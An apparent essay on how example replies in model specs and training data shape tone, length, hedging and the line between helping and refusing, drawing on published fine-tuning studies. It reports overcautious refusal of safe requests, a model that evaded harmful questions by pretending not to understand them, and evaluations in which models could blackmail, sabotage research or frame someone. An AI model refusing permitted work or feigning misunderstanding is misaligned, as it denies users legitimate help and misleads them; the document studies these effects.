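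A single long counterexample rules out the narrow rule for the learner in the calculation, but a model trained on 999 short replies and one long one will mostly learn to write short replies, because that minimises the loss. A spec author who adds one long example may therefore correct human readers' impression but barely change a model trained on thousands of drafts.

Repetition also affects people and training programs differently. Navarro and colleagues' drinker would learn nothing new from a second bottle of the same beer, but a training program that processes the same reply three times adjusts the weights three times. It also counts ten thousand replies from one drafting model as ten thousand separate examples, though a person who knew their origin might count them as only a few.

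## How examples set tone, length and format

Opening words, lists and length are easy to measure, so they are the most direct test of whether examples teach more than the rule they illustrate. This section starts with evidence about people, who still write many of the examples that models learn from.

### What sample questions did to crowdworkers

Crowdworkers have written many of the datasets used to test language models, working from a short task description and a few sample questions. In *Don't Blame the Annotator*, Parmar, Mishra and colleagues (2022) examined the instructions for 14 such datasets and identified the most common word pattern in each set of samples. On average, 72.7% of a dataset's samples shared that pattern, as did about 60% of the questions that workers went on to write. DROP, for example, tests numerical reasoning about a passage, which covers much more than counting.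 Seven of its ten samples began "How many", followed by a word such as "yards" or "touchdowns", as did 62.5% of the collected questions.

Workers might have favoured these patterns anyway, since "how long" is the obvious way to ask about duration, so Parmar and colleagues collected questions for two of the tasks from ten graduate students, with and without samples. "How long" accounted for 38% of the questions about duration without samples and 68% with them. On the other task, "What is the name" rose from 8% to 32%, and the number of different patterns fell from nine to five. The group was small, but the differences are large enough to suggest that the samples caused much of the repetition.

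A larger set of samples did not guarantee variety. In Quoref, which tests whether readers can work out who or what a phrase refers to, four of the eleven samples asked for a name in nearly the same words, and so did 57% of the collected training questions. Someone imitating a spec's examples could likewise overuse a phrase that appears in only a third of them.

To test how this affects models, Parmar and colleagues trained some only on questions with the common pattern, then tested them on questions with and without it. On DROP, the model scored 75.7 out of 100 on questions with the pattern and 31.8 on the others. Across six other datasets, a small version of T5, an older language model, scored about 16% lower on questions without the pattern, and a larger version about 8% lower. Training on the full mix of questions closed the gap on DROP, where the model scored 78.9 on questions without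 the pattern and 76 on those with it. The questions without the pattern were evidently no harder, and the model had done badly on them because it had never seen any. On Quoref, however, the small T5 model still scored nearly 14 points lower on questions without the pattern, although they made up 43% of its training data.

An ordinary test would have hidden much of this weakness, because the test questions came from the same process and 62% of them also had the pattern. A developer would have the same problem if its contractors wrote both the training replies and the test cases from one set of exemplars. If every exemplar ended with a question, a model that ended all its replies that way would look normal. Parmar and colleagues suggest keeping a growing pool of varied examples and showing each worker a different random sample from it.

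### How few examples it takes

In *LIMA* (2023), Zhou, Liu and colleagues took a 65-billion-parameter model that had only learned to continue text and trained it on 1,000 requests and replies. They proposed that a model gets nearly all its knowledge from learning to continue text, and that later training mostly teaches it which format to use with users. They therefore varied the requests but kept the replies uniform. From the Stack Exchange forums, they dropped answers shorter than 1,200 characters or longer than 4,096, and any written in the first person. They wrote 200 of the replies themselves, many of which acknowledged the question before answering it. In blind comparisons, people rated the model's replies as good as GPT-4's or better 43% of the time.

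A small number of added examples was enough to change the model's format. The original 1,000 examples were all single exchanges. When Zhou and colleagues added 30 longer dialogues and trained the model again, the share of excellent replies in ten test conversations rose from 45.2% to 76.1%.

Zhou and colleagues also added six examples whose requests specified a structure, such as a product page with three named sections. Without them, when asked for a coffee shop's marketing plan in five named parts, the model had written an executive summary and a list of its own. With them, it used all five headings, though it had never trained on a marketing plan. The examples taught it to use whatever structure the user requested, rather than a single layout. The researchers gave no success rate for this test.

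The model's replies can closely resemble its training data. In one training example, a nervous researcher asks for advice before a first conference, and the reply offers reassurance, a list of tips and a closing word of encouragement. When a parent said their clever six-year-old daughter found other children boring, the trained model praised the daughter, listed ideas and ended with encouragement. One pair of replies is not enough to tell whether the model copied this format, because plenty of advice on the internet has it too. Zhou and colleagues did not train a second model on the same content in another style for comparison.

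In *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) measured more directly what such training changes. For each token in a tuned chat model's reply, they checked how likely its base model, which had only learned to continue text, was to write the same one. In one pair of models, the token was the base model's first choice 77.7% of the time and among its top three 92.2% of the time. Most of the remaining tokens belonged to words such as "However", "Remember" and "Here are some", and the differences were largest near the start of a reply. If that holds for other kinds of training, the opening sentence of an example response, like the tobacco reply's remark on regulation, probably has more influence than a sentence in the middle.

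They then tried to get the same manner from base models without further training, using a 671-word prompt of general instructions and three sample replies. The samples restated the question in a friendly way, gave a numbered list where one suited, and closed with a short summary. With this prompt, the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model scored 4.33 out of 5 on average, close to the 4.47 of its tuned version. Its replies averaged 200 words, compared with 87 when the prompt contained plain, short sample answers instead. The two prompts also had different general instructions, so the examples can't explain the whole difference. Examples can also shorten replies, since the same model averaged 162 words with no examples and 87 with the short ones. Some of that drop may be because the model rambled less, as base models are prone to rambling.

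The subject matter of the examples seems to have mattered little. When Lin and colleagues replaced the three examples with three others, the average reply from another model, Mistral 7B, stayed at 186 words and its score barely changed. With a single example, the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model scored 4.62, compared with 4.67 for its tuned version. Most of these scores came from GPT-4, which may favor numbered lists and summaries, although human judges agreed with its choices about 88% of the time.

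### Style transfers faster than knowledge

Developers who train a model on many thousands of another model's replies can see which features the trained model picks up first. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) trained small open models on ChatGPT's answers and compared the trained models with ChatGPT. To estimate the closest match they could expect, they also compared ChatGPT's answers with a second set of its own answers to the same questions.

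| Similarity to ChatGPT | Before training | 20 million tokens | 80 million tokens | 150 million tokens | ChatGPT's second answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses a list when ChatGPT does | 13% | 50% | 67% | 81% | 83% |
| Includes a summary paragraph when ChatGPT does | 2% | 40% | 42% | 48% | 55% |
| Correlation with the length of ChatGPT's answer | −0.11 | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| Has an authoritative tone, as judged by GPT-4 | 57% | 99% | 98% | 98% | 98% |

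Tone needed the least data to reach the ceiling. Lists needed more, probably because the model had to learn which questions call for one. Factual knowledge did not transfer the same way. On a test of factual questions, the 7-billion-parameter model's score fell from 17 to 10 after this training, while ChatGPT scored 31. Yet crowdworkers rated about 70% of the best imitation model's answers as equal to ChatGPT's or better, because they sounded just as confident and well organised.

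The exception was training on 6,000 short factual questions and answers written by ChatGPT, which raised the 7-billion-parameter model's score from 17 to 22. Gudibande and colleagues concluded that imitation can teach a narrow skill if the examples cover it closely. This suggests that a few hundred example replies about business plans in a spec would teach a model to sound knowledgeable about business long before they improved its advice.

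Fine-tuning can still teach a model to copy the style of its examples without matching their skill. *A Unifying Lens on Supervised Fine-Tuning Through Target Distribution Design* (2026) describes a model trained in the standard way on 15,000 worked solutions written as long monologues. The model reproduced their length and tone, but its replies were longer and considerably less accurate than those of models trained by the other methods tested.

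A personal voice is harder to copy than an assistant's. *Catch Me If You Can?* (2025) gave models five samples of an ordinary person's writing and asked for new text in the same style. An authorship-verification program accepted about 96% of the imitations of news writing, 95% of emails, 68% of Reddit posts and 19% of blog entries. Matching the length of the samples to the requested text made almost no difference for news and email. OpenAI's preferred tone is calm and direct, which is probably closer to news and email than to a blog, so a few examples may convey it well. A developer who wanted a more unusual character would likely need more than five.

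### Length is harder to predict

Several experiments suggest that models learn how long their replies should be from the examples they are trained on. *Long Is More for Alignment* (2024) trained a model on only the 1,000 longest examples in Alpaca, a set of 52,000 instructions and replies. Its replies were longer on average than those of a model trained on the full set. In *π²* (2026), a 4-billion-parameter model learned from reasoning written by a larger one, and its outputs came to closely resemble the larger model's in length. The researchers intended this, though they noted that some answers had become too wordy.

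Training and prompting affect length differently. *Small Updates, Big Doubts* (2026) measured a 3-billion-parameter Llama model's answers to trivia questions. They averaged 7.1 tokens at first, 5.9 with short sample answers in the prompt and 4.0 after training. The standard deviation barely changed with the samples in the prompt (from 4.3 to 4.4), but training cut it to 1.6. The model could still give long answers when prompted with short samples, but training mostly removed them. Examples in the prompt might therefore work better for a developer who wants a default length that can still vary with the question.

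In small artificial tasks, the examples in a prompt can fix the exact length of the answer. *Single-Position Intervention Fails* (2026) studied models that learned tasks, such as repeating a word, from examples in the prompt. The researchers copied the internal activity from a run on one task into a run on another to see whether the model would switch tasks. This always worked when both tasks called for the same number of output tokens, and never worked when a repetition task called for three or four tokens instead of two. They inferred that the model's internal representation of the task included the exact length of the answer. The test used only 15 cases per pair of tasks, and the answers were only a few tokens long, so the result may not apply to longer documents such as business plans.

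Training on short answers can also make replies longer. *Brevity is the soul of sustainability* (2025) trained Phi-3-mini, a small model prone to long replies, on short answers written by people. Its replies became longer relative to the human answers, by 24% on one dataset and 26% on another. The researchers suggested that there was too little training to change the model's earlier behavior, or that the training had disrupted its ability to end a reply. The second problem could arise if the training program leaves the end-of-answer marker out of the loss.

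Preference pairs can also change the length of a model's replies by accident. By the arithmetic in the previous section, a feature that both replies share should cancel out in a reward model. *Diverse, not Short* (2025) trained a model directly on pairs, without a reward model, and kept the better and worse replies at comparable lengths. The model still learned to write longer replies. The researchers suspected that too many pairs contained two long replies. A developer who balances length within each pair would therefore be wise to check the average length of the whole set too.

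Another option is to make length part of the request. *Controlled Diversity* (2025) added length requirements to the prompts in an existing training set, so that the model could learn to connect the length of a reply with the user's request. Ordinary demonstration training worked well, but the models could not handle lengths outside the range they had trained on. A model trained only on requests for 200 to 500 words may be unable to write a good 20-word answer.

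Examples pass on layout and general tone more reliably than other surface features. One to three sample replies in a prompt can be enough to make a base model write like an assistant, and six can teach a trained model to handle a new kind of layout. When the examples are all short or all long, replies usually move towards that length, but they may overshoot it or even move away from it. A layout shared by a handful of examples is therefore more of a concern than a shared length, unless someone plans to expand the examples into thousands of replies.

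### When an instruction and the examples disagree

Camassa and Shiller (2026), in *Do as I Say, Not as I Do*, tested how far a written instruction can override contrary examples. They gave 13 models an instruction, followed by 1 to 50 exchanges in which prewritten assistant replies contradicted it. Then they asked one more question and recorded whether the model followed the instruction or the replies. The instructions covered tone (casual with emoji, or formal and academic), the language of a translation, the programming language of an answer, and whether to express a liking for being helpful.

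On average, the models followed such instructions 43% of the time. Hermes-4 70B fell to 50% or lower after a single contrary reply, whereas GPT-5.2 without reasoning did so only after 43, and the average across models was about 12. When the instruction was to repeat one fixed phrase, the models followed it only 27% of the time. Camassa and Shiller attributed this difference to variety, because a pattern of identical contrary replies is easier to continue than one of varied full sentences. If this also holds for parts of a reply, a fixed formula such as an opening "Sorry" could be harder to override than a general tone.

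GPT-5.2 followed instructions on things like tone and language 92% of the time when it reasoned before answering, up from 57%, and Hermes-4 70B improved from 4% to 60%. But reasoning can also lead a model to follow the examples instead of the instructions. In one test, the user asked for translations into Russian and 43 earlier replies were in French. Hermes-4 went back and forth in its written reasoning, concluded that the user had probably meant French, and translated into French. This closely resembles the inference about suspicious coincidences, and a person might have drawn the same conclusion.

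The test used models from early 2026, and developers have since released stronger ones. Unlike examples in a spec, the contrary replies appeared as the assistant's own earlier turns, were not labeled as examples, and came after the instruction. The test also did not cover length. Still, long chats in which a model has already answered a dozen questions formally are fairly common, and the results suggest that the model may stop following a user's early request for a casual tone.

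A single contrary sentence can sometimes override an instruction. *Lexical Redefinition Reveals Context-Sensitive Instruction Following* (2026) told a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model to use one word in place of another, for example "letter" for a mouse. The model then tended to complete sentences with "letter". After one more sentence used "mouse" in its ordinary sense, the model went back to preferring "mouse", although nobody had told it to treat that sentence as a correction. Without the instruction, such sentences had little effect. The study tested only next-word choice in one fairly small model, so it is weak evidence of how a larger model would handle a rule about tone.

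Adding examples may weaken an instruction even when every example follows it. In *When Does Few-Shot Prompting Help?* (2026), researchers asked models to sort news articles into categories and reply with only the category's name, as every example in the prompt did. Llama 3.3 70B had trouble keeping to the format, which the researchers attributed to the prompt getting longer as they added examples.

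Training a model on long examples can make it less responsive to a request for less reasoning. GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, has a setting for how much it should reason. *π²* trained it on worked solutions with a median length of 1,480 tokens, and its outputs grew much longer, especially when the setting was low. None of the examples told the model to ignore the setting.

Telling a model where the replies came from can help it give them less weight. In a further test with six models, Camassa and Shiller explained in the instruction that they had written the assistant's replies in advance and would stop at some point. Five of the six then followed the instruction more often, and Gemma-3 12B rose from 14% to 54%. Llama 3.3 70B fell from 100% to 52%, though this may have been partly chance because there were only 15 trials for each number of replies.

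## How examples set hedging and the line between helping and refusing

OpenAI wrote in March 2026 that "be honest" is a good value "but not a complete decision procedure". Its example was the conflict between honesty and warmth, which the Spec settles with a written rule that a model should be polite but not tell white lies. OpenAI lists communicating uncertainty well among the skills that explicit rules may never fully capture. According to Newsroom America, honesty in the Spec's October 2026 edition includes being truthful about what the model is uncertain about.

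Suppose a user asks when a minor Victorian architect was born, and the model gives 1841 a 60% chance of being right. It could answer "1841, though I'm not certain", "probably the early 1840s" or "I don't know". All three are truthful. The principle doesn't say how much doubt the model needs before mentioning it, or how strongly and in what words to express it. Every sample reply to a factual question demonstrates a choice on each of these points, even if its author was thinking about something else.

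### What a model says when it doesn't know

In *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) tested how much such replies matter by training copies of Llama 2 7B, a small open model, to answer trivia questions. Before training, they sampled 12 answers to each question and counted the wrong ones to measure how unfamiliar it was. They then varied the example answers and kept the rest of the training the same.

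One copy of the model was given the correct answer to every question, and it gave more wrong answers as the test questions became less familiar. Another copy was given "I don't know" as the answer to the unfamiliar questions, and it said "I don't know" more often as the test questions became less familiar. A third copy was given just as many "I don't know" answers, but they weren't matched to the unfamiliar questions, and how often it said "I don't know" didn't depend on how familiar the test question was. The number of hedged examples therefore mattered less than which questions they were paired with.

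Kang and colleagues explain this as a blind guess. If nothing in the model connects a question to its answer, the model can still lower its loss by learning what replies to such questions usually look like. In demonstration training, it minimises loss by matching how often each kind of reply appears in the examples. The researchers tested this with multiple-choice questions, making the answer to every unfamiliar training example either B or C. On unfamiliar test questions, the model's predictions moved towards half B and half C. The model learned this preference, which has nothing to do with honesty, in the same way as it learned to say "I don't know".

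The right amount of hedging in an exemplar depends on what the model knows, which the author usually can't see. An author who looks up the architect and writes "1841" is being honest, but a model that has never come across the architect learns from that reply to state a year it doesn't know. The small models that Gudibande and colleagues trained on ChatGPT's answers may have had this problem, since they picked up its authoritative tone but little of its factual knowledge.

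In reinforcement learning, the reward values set the same choices. Kang and colleagues gave a model 2 points for a correct answer and took away 3 for a wrong one. The model guessed on unfamiliar questions when declining to answer also lost 3 points, but declined when declining scored 0. A model with probability p of being right expects 2p − 3(1 − p) = 5p − 3 points from answering, so if declining scores 0, it should answer only when p is above 0.6. If declining lost 1 point, the threshold would be 0.4. A developer who picks these numbers decides when the model should admit ignorance, and either threshold is consistent with the rule "be honest about uncertainty."

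Longer replies allow subtler hedging. Kang and colleagues also trained models to write biographies and plot summaries, with 2 points for each true fact and minus 3 for each false one. Checking every fact during training would have been too slow, so a reward model estimated the score. One reward model learned from answers written by GPT-3.5, and it scored answers on unfamiliar subjects far too high. Another learned from Llama 2 7B's own answers, which were mostly wrong on unfamiliar subjects, so it learned to score them low. Training with the second reward model raised the share of true facts from 47% to 64% in biographies and from 45% to 80% in plot summaries. With the first, the shares were 53% and 54%.

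The improved model hedged mainly by leaving things out. When asked about *Sam and Friends*, an old television puppet show, the model trained only on demonstrations described a small, yellow, furry dog and its owner Jimmy. The model trained with the stricter reward wrote only that the show was a series of short films featuring puppets, which is much closer, and didn't add "I think" or "I'm not sure". A user can't tell whether such a reply is short because the model was unsure or because there is little to say. The reward made the model more accurate but didn't teach it to disclose its doubts, which is a separate matter under a principle about honesty.

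These experiments used one small model, and most of the questions had a single correct answer. Kang and colleagues also note that their account covers only wholly unfamiliar questions, while many real questions are partly familiar. The architect's birth year is partly familiar to a model that is 60% sure of it, and the wording of a hedge matters most in such cases.

### Two examples and the space between them

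A model also has to decide whether to help at all. If requests are placed on a scale from 0 (harmless) to 1 (clearly harmful), the model should refuse those above some line. If a spec's two examples show the model helping with a request at 0.2 and refusing one at 0.8, the line lies somewhere between them. The learner's prior, meaning what it believed before it saw the examples, determines where in that range it places the line.

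If the learner initially thought every position for the line equally likely, it now gives a request at 0.5 a 50% chance of falling above the line. If the author moves the refused exemplar from 0.8 to 0.6, that chance rises to 75%, even though the principle's wording is the same. A cautious prior has the same effect. If the exemplars stay at 0.2 and 0.8, but the learner initially thought the line three times as likely to be in the lower half of the scale as in the upper half, the chance is also 75%. Two models trained on the same exemplars could therefore treat the same request differently because of their earlier training.

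Researchers use scales like this one, with coarser steps. *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?* (2026) sorted 300 requests on ten sensitive topics into five levels, from clearly safe to clearly harmful, and made the borderline level twice as large as any other. The study also sorted replies into full refusal, partial refusal, partial compliance and full compliance, which a single line can't represent.

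How much a model helps can also depend on how the user words the request. In an example from OpenAI, two users ask for the same technical details of a circuit for igniting a pyrotechnic compound from a distance. OpenAI's o3 model answered in full when the request read like an engineering exercise, and refused when it began by asking how to light the compound. *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?* (2025) tests for this by rewording requests without changing their meaning and checking whether the model switches from accepting to refusing. If small changes in wording can have this effect, an example response shows where to draw the line only for requests worded like the one in the example.

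### Refusals that spread to safe requests

Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023), in *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, added 100 to 2,000 safety examples to 20,000 ordinary instructions and trained small open models on the mixture. GPT-3.5-turbo wrote the safety replies, most of which were refusals. Adding 500 to 1,000 safety examples was enough to make the models much less harmful without lowering their scores on general tests of ability.

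With 2,000 examples, however, the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model gave overcautious replies to more than half of 50 safe test questions that used alarming words innocently, such as "Where can I shoot a photo?" Bianchi and colleagues suspected that the training set had too few safe requests that looked dangerous. On the imagined scale, the refused requests were mostly near the top and the ordinary instructions near the bottom, so a rule based on words such as "kill" and "shoot" would have fitted the examples about as well as a rule based on harm.

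Some of the refused requests were far from the most harmful. In one training example, the user asks for a list of the worst insults, and GPT-3.5-turbo declines and recommends kindness. Plenty of people would have written the list. The researchers reviewed the replies for safety and appropriateness but kept this one, so the training data included a refusal of a request quite low on the scale of harm.

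The form of the training requests also affected what the models refused. The original safety data were questions, such as "How do I break into a house?", which the researchers rewrote as instructions, such as a request for a step-by-step guide. Models trained on the questions complied with harmful instructions more often than models trained on the instructions. A developer who writes all its refusal examples as questions may end up with a model that mainly refuses questions.

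Bianchi and colleagues also looked at a chat model trained partly on an older dataset, in which the assistant often dodged harmful questions by claiming not to understand them. The model often did the same when given harmful instructions. It had learned to avoid helping and to be evasive about why, which would be hard to reconcile with a principle of honesty.

### What annotators preferred

People who rate replies also bring preferences that aren't in their instructions. In *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024) describe an OpenAI experiment in which some annotators favoured replies that gave a US suicide hotline number to users who mentioned self-harm, though the number would not have helped users outside the US. They also warn that vague instructions can lead annotators to rely on personal biases, which can make models overcautious or judgmental.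 They don't report how many annotators preferred the hotline, so the example shows only that such preferences can affect rankings.

The researchers describe a failed training run in which annotators who knew OpenAI's policies well collected four replies to each request and rated them from 1 to 7. The researchers had asked for varied replies but hadn't said how often a safe request should come with a bad refusal. Only a third of the safe requests had one, so refusals appeared as good replies three times as often as bad ones. The first model trained on these ratings refused every safe request in the test set, even though the safety data made up only 1% of the reward model's training data.

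The reward model gave refusals of safe requests almost the same score as helpful replies, because its training data had too few comparisons in which a refusal was rated worse. The researchers fixed this by replacing one of the worse replies to each safe request with a refusal from a list of about 50. No single rating was wrong, so a reviewer reading the examples one at a time would probably have missed the problem.

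Even with the corrected data, the model remained cautious. Mu and colleagues compared it with a model trained only on helpfulness and with one trained by their own method. Members of their team, who knew the policy well, judged about 350 replies from each model:

| Training | Replies without disallowed content | Safe requests the model didn't refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness data only | 93.6% | 98.1% |
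| With annotators' safety ratings | 100% | 84.7% |
| With rule-based rewards | 97.3% | 97.0% |

The rule-based method breaks a policy into small yes-or-no statements, such as "the reply contains a short apology" or "the reply criticises the user". A language model estimates how likely each statement is to be true, and the training program adds a weighted sum of these estimates to the ordinary reward. The developer can therefore see and change each choice about the manner of a refusal separately. The researchers needed only 518 hand-labelled replies to tune the grading prompts. They doubt that the method would work as well for essay quality, for example, which is hard to break into such statements.

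One rule in this experiment was that firm refusals should include a brief apology. The compliant replies to the copyright requests in OpenAI's Spec all begin with "Sorry". This may reflect a similar internal rule, since OpenAI says the Spec doesn't record every internal policy distinction, but a reader who has only the Spec would take it for an unstated choice. Outsiders who reuse the examples would pass on the apology without knowing whether anyone had decided on it.

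### From refusing to answering in part

With GPT-5, OpenAI changed how it draws the line between helping and refusing. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes training that judges the safety of the reply instead of the intent behind the request. The model learns to answer directly, give general guidance without operational detail, or decline with a short reason and some alternatives. A grader scores each reply from 0 to 1 for safety and for helpfulness, and the reward is the product of the two scores.

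Some invented scores, calculated as safety times usefulness, show the effect. A bare refusal that is safe but nearly useless might score 1 × 0.1 = 0.1. Full instructions for something dangerous might score 0.2 × 1 = 0.2. A general explanation that is safe and fairly useful might score 1 × 0.6 = 0.6, so the model learns to give that.

To isolate the effect, Yuan and colleagues trained two models that differed only in their safety training. On 2,000 requests from real use, human reviewers rated the model trained with the new method about as safe as the one trained to refuse (0.90 against 0.87). They judged it more helpful 53% of the time, against 30% for the other, with the rest ties. The reviewers hadn't seen OpenAI's policy, so their ratings didn't simply repeat the grader's. Unsafe replies to questions about biological risks were also less severe, with 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's carrying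 moderate or high potential for harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's. GPT-5 differed from o3 in many other ways, so that comparison is weaker evidence about the training method.

This method makes the choice between helping and refusing matter somewhat less, but it leaves more for examples to show. A partial answer involves more decisions than a bare refusal, such as how much detail to give, which alternatives to offer and in what order. For example, OpenAI's policy allows "broad overviews" of how car thieves work. A sample reply could show a model how broad an overview should be by naming the tools, or by saying only that thieves exploit weak locks. GPT-5's reply about the pyrotechnic circuit declined to give figures, then cited fire-safety standards, recommended certified equipment and offered to draft a checklist for vendors. A grader that rewards constructive alternatives would favour endings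 like this one, and the model might start adding them where nobody needs them.

Later research has mostly gone in the same direction. *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a shift from bare refusals towards explanations and safer alternatives. Its method aims to change how a refusal reads without changing the decision to refuse.

Over-refusal hasn't disappeared. *Blind Refusal* (2026) cites an earlier comparison of 32 leading systems in which safer models tended to refuse harmless requests more often, with a rank correlation of 0.89. It also argues that the usual tests define the problem too narrowly, because they count a refusal as mistaken only if the request is safe. The study looks at requests for help getting round unjust, absurd or illegitimate rules, where a refusal may be wrong even though the request involves breaking a rule. Examples arranged on a scale of harm don't address whether the rule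 is legitimate, so they would leave that question to the model's prior.

Letting a model reason before it answers helps only partly. In *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards*, Kim and Kumar (2026) gave 1,000 harmful requests to four open models and found that their reasoning rarely explored a harmful reading of the request. When it did, the final answer tended to become harmful. Kim and Kumar concluded that the reasoning often acts as a "rubber stamp" for a decision already made. Their test used plainly harmful requests, so it is indirect evidence about ambiguous ones.

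The remedy was to reward a model for considering harmful readings of a request in its reasoning and, separately, for giving a safe answer. The resulting model, with 1.5 billion parameters, balanced safety and over-refusal better than other open models of its size, and performed about as well as a 7-billion-parameter model trained by an earlier method. Training of this kind is meant to teach the model to work out which side of the line an ambiguous request falls on, but it doesn't teach the model where the developer wants that line to be.

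### Examples with obvious answers

Examples close to the line show where it lies, and critics have faulted OpenAI's Spec for offering too few. In *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, Mowshowitz complained in February 2025 that the examples often come from the "most convenient world", where several considerations all point to the same answer. He wanted examples from the least convenient world, which would show where the line should be. In November 2026, he made this his main new criticism of the revised Spec.

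In the 2025 review, he pointed to a pair of examples about abusive language, in which one user asks the model to roast them and another wants abuse aimed at a coworker. The examples differ in both the target and how explicitly the user asked for abuse, so a reader can't tell which difference decided the outcome. When the answer is obvious, people may disagree only about how the reply is worded, and some of his other objections in that review concerned hedging. He found "you might consider" too tentative for a reply that should have urged the user to act, and he saw no need for the model to disclaim expertise before commenting on how someone held a knife.

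OpenAI's advice to avoid extraneous ambiguity is compatible with using difficult examples, because a request can be both clear and difficult. Ambiguity is extraneous when the reader doesn't know the facts, such as who the user is or what they want, while a request is difficult when the facts are clear but the principles still conflict. Mowshowitz is in effect holding OpenAI to its own standard, since the company says its examples should bring out hard conflicts. It also compares the Spec to a constitution supplemented by case law, and courts spend most of their effort on disputed cases.

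The tobacco example is a fair test of both views, because OpenAI chose it to show outsiders what its examples look like. The model should obviously help, since the business is legal, the user has said nothing suspicious, and even the violating reply isn't a refusal. It is nearly as obvious, to anyone who has just read a section called "Assume best intentions", that the reply shouldn't start with a moral lecture. But the example contains almost no extraneous ambiguity, since the request is one plain sentence.

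But how much an example teaches a model depends on how the model would have responded without it. Mowshowitz reads the tobacco example already expecting the model to help. A model as overcautious as Bianchi and colleagues' LLaMA might well lecture the founder or refuse, so the example would rule out much of what that model was likely to do. An author can't tell from the text alone whether an example is too easy, and would have to check what the model does without it.

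A harder example could be just as clear about what the user wants. The user might also ask for a marketing section aimed at people who have recently given up smoking, in a country where such advertising is lawful. Respecting a lawful business would then conflict with not helping it undermine other people's efforts to quit, and "Assume best intentions" doesn't resolve that conflict. If the compliant reply included the section, or declined it but provided the rest of the plan, readers would learn something the principle hadn't made plain.

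Such an exemplar has drawbacks. Authors rarely misjudge easy cases, but reasonable people at OpenAI could disagree about marketing to former smokers, and the exemplar would set the line wherever the winning side put it. A model might also draw the wrong lesson, for example that it should be wary of marketing, or of tobacco in general. To prevent that, the author would need a second exemplar with the same request aimed at smokers who already buy a rival brand, and a reply that helps in full. One exemplar in OpenAI's usual format can't do this, because it shows which of two replies to the same request is acceptable, and locating the line between requests takes two requests that differ in one respect.

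Requests on which current models disagree would be a sensible place to look for such pairs. Each pair would take up two places in a set of examples that OpenAI deliberately keeps small. OpenAI could instead put the pairs in its larger test sets and leave the easy examples in the Spec, but people who read only the Spec would still have to guess where the line falls.

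## What happens when a language model drafts the examples

A developer that wanted matched pairs of requests for every principle in its spec would need thousands, and would probably have a model write them. Anthropic already has Claude draft much of this kind of material. When it announced its January 2026 constitution, Anthropic said that Claude uses the document to produce conversations, replies that fit the constitution's values, and rankings of possible replies, which can help train later Claude models.

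### From a principle to a training set

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic used Claude to write examples in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and Claude gives advice. Claude first read the constitution and a summary of the behaviour that worried the researchers, then listed the relevant principles. For each principle, it invented types of request, then scenarios, then the user's message, which it reviewed and rewrote. It then drafted a reply under extra instructions to follow the constitution. Finally, a fresh copy of Claude read the exchange alongside the relevant section of the constitution and rewrote the reply to follow that section more closely.

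The final rewrite made the most difference. A model trained on the finished set misbehaved in about 1% of test scenarios that offered it a chance to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Without the rewrite, the rate was 19%, compared with 22% before any of this training.

Anthropic used a similar process to write documents that resemble web pages, and added a step that scored each document for consistency with the constitution and discarded those that scored poorly. It instructed the reviewing model to focus on content rather than formatting or framing. It also asked the model to consider style and phrasing, but only to judge whether the text read as if written by a model that had internalised the constitution, a standard that texts of many lengths and tones can meet.

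Kutasov and colleagues print one finished example, chosen at random. A security architect for a power grid asks what share of the network an automated defence should be allowed to affect without human approval. The reply, which is over 500 words long, praises the architect for thinking carefully, declines to recommend a number, discusses several considerations, and offers to help structure a meeting. Declining to give a number probably reflects the constitution's emphasis on human oversight. But Anthropic also wants Claude to speak frankly and treat users as intelligent adults, so a reply that suggested a figure and explained its risks might have fitted the constitution just as well. The opening praise and the closing offer are harder to trace to any principle.

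### A principle about health information

An invented principle makes it easier to separate the choices. Suppose a spec tells the model to "give health information that lets people decide for themselves", and the drafting model invents a runner who asks whether it is all right to take ibuprofen every day this week for a sore knee. Here are two ways it could reply:

| Open choice | Cautious draft | Direct draft |
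|---|---|---|
| Opening | Recommends asking a doctor or pharmacist first | Answers that most healthy adults can |
| Dose | Refers the runner to the packet | Up to 400 mg at a time and 1,200 mg a day without medical advice |
| Length | 250 words | 70 words |
| Confidence | "May be suitable for some people" | "Fine for most people", followed by who should avoid it |

Both drafts include a warning for people with stomach ulcers or kidney disease and leave the decision to the runner. A reviewer who checks them against the principle will pass both, but would reject a reply that refused to discuss ibuprofen or one that ordered the runner to stop running.

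A strict reviewer might object that nobody can decide about a medicine without knowing the dose. Under that reading, which is reasonable, the principle would require the dose instead of leaving it optional. But the reviewer is often the same model as the drafter or a closely related one, so if the drafter didn't treat the dose as necessary, the reviewer probably won't either.

A filter changes the mix of replies only if it passes one kind more often than another. Suppose 90% of the drafting model's replies open cautiously, by sending the reader to a doctor. If the filter passes 80% of both cautious and direct replies, 90% of the surviving replies still open that way. If it passes 95% of cautious replies and 80% of direct ones, the share rises to 0.855 / (0.855 + 0.08), or about 91%. Either way, the developer has thousands of replies that all comply with the principle, and a model trained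 on them may learn to treat the cautious opening as part of the rule.

The drafting model also writes the user requests. Kutasov and colleagues noticed that the user messages Claude wrote were often long and well organised, gave more background than people usually do, and started with "Hi there" or the user's name. A model trained on such requests gets little practice with short messages like "ibuprofen every day ok?" OpenAI's test prompts, which a model helped to write, could have the same problem.

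### One writer and ten thousand replies

Ten people writing example health replies would disagree on some points. A nurse might readily give doses, while a lawyer might send everyone to a doctor. If half the writers always recommend a doctor first and half never do, the finished set of examples is split evenly, and readers can see that the developer accepts both.

A drafting model usually writes each reply in a separate session with the same weights. If it has a fixed 90% probability of opening with the doctor, the share of such openings over ten thousand similar requests will typically differ from 90% by only about 0.3 percentage points. Running the process again would therefore give almost the same mix, whereas hiring ten different people might not. The model also has no memory of its earlier replies, so it can't notice that it has overused a phrase, as a person might after typing it two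 hundred times.

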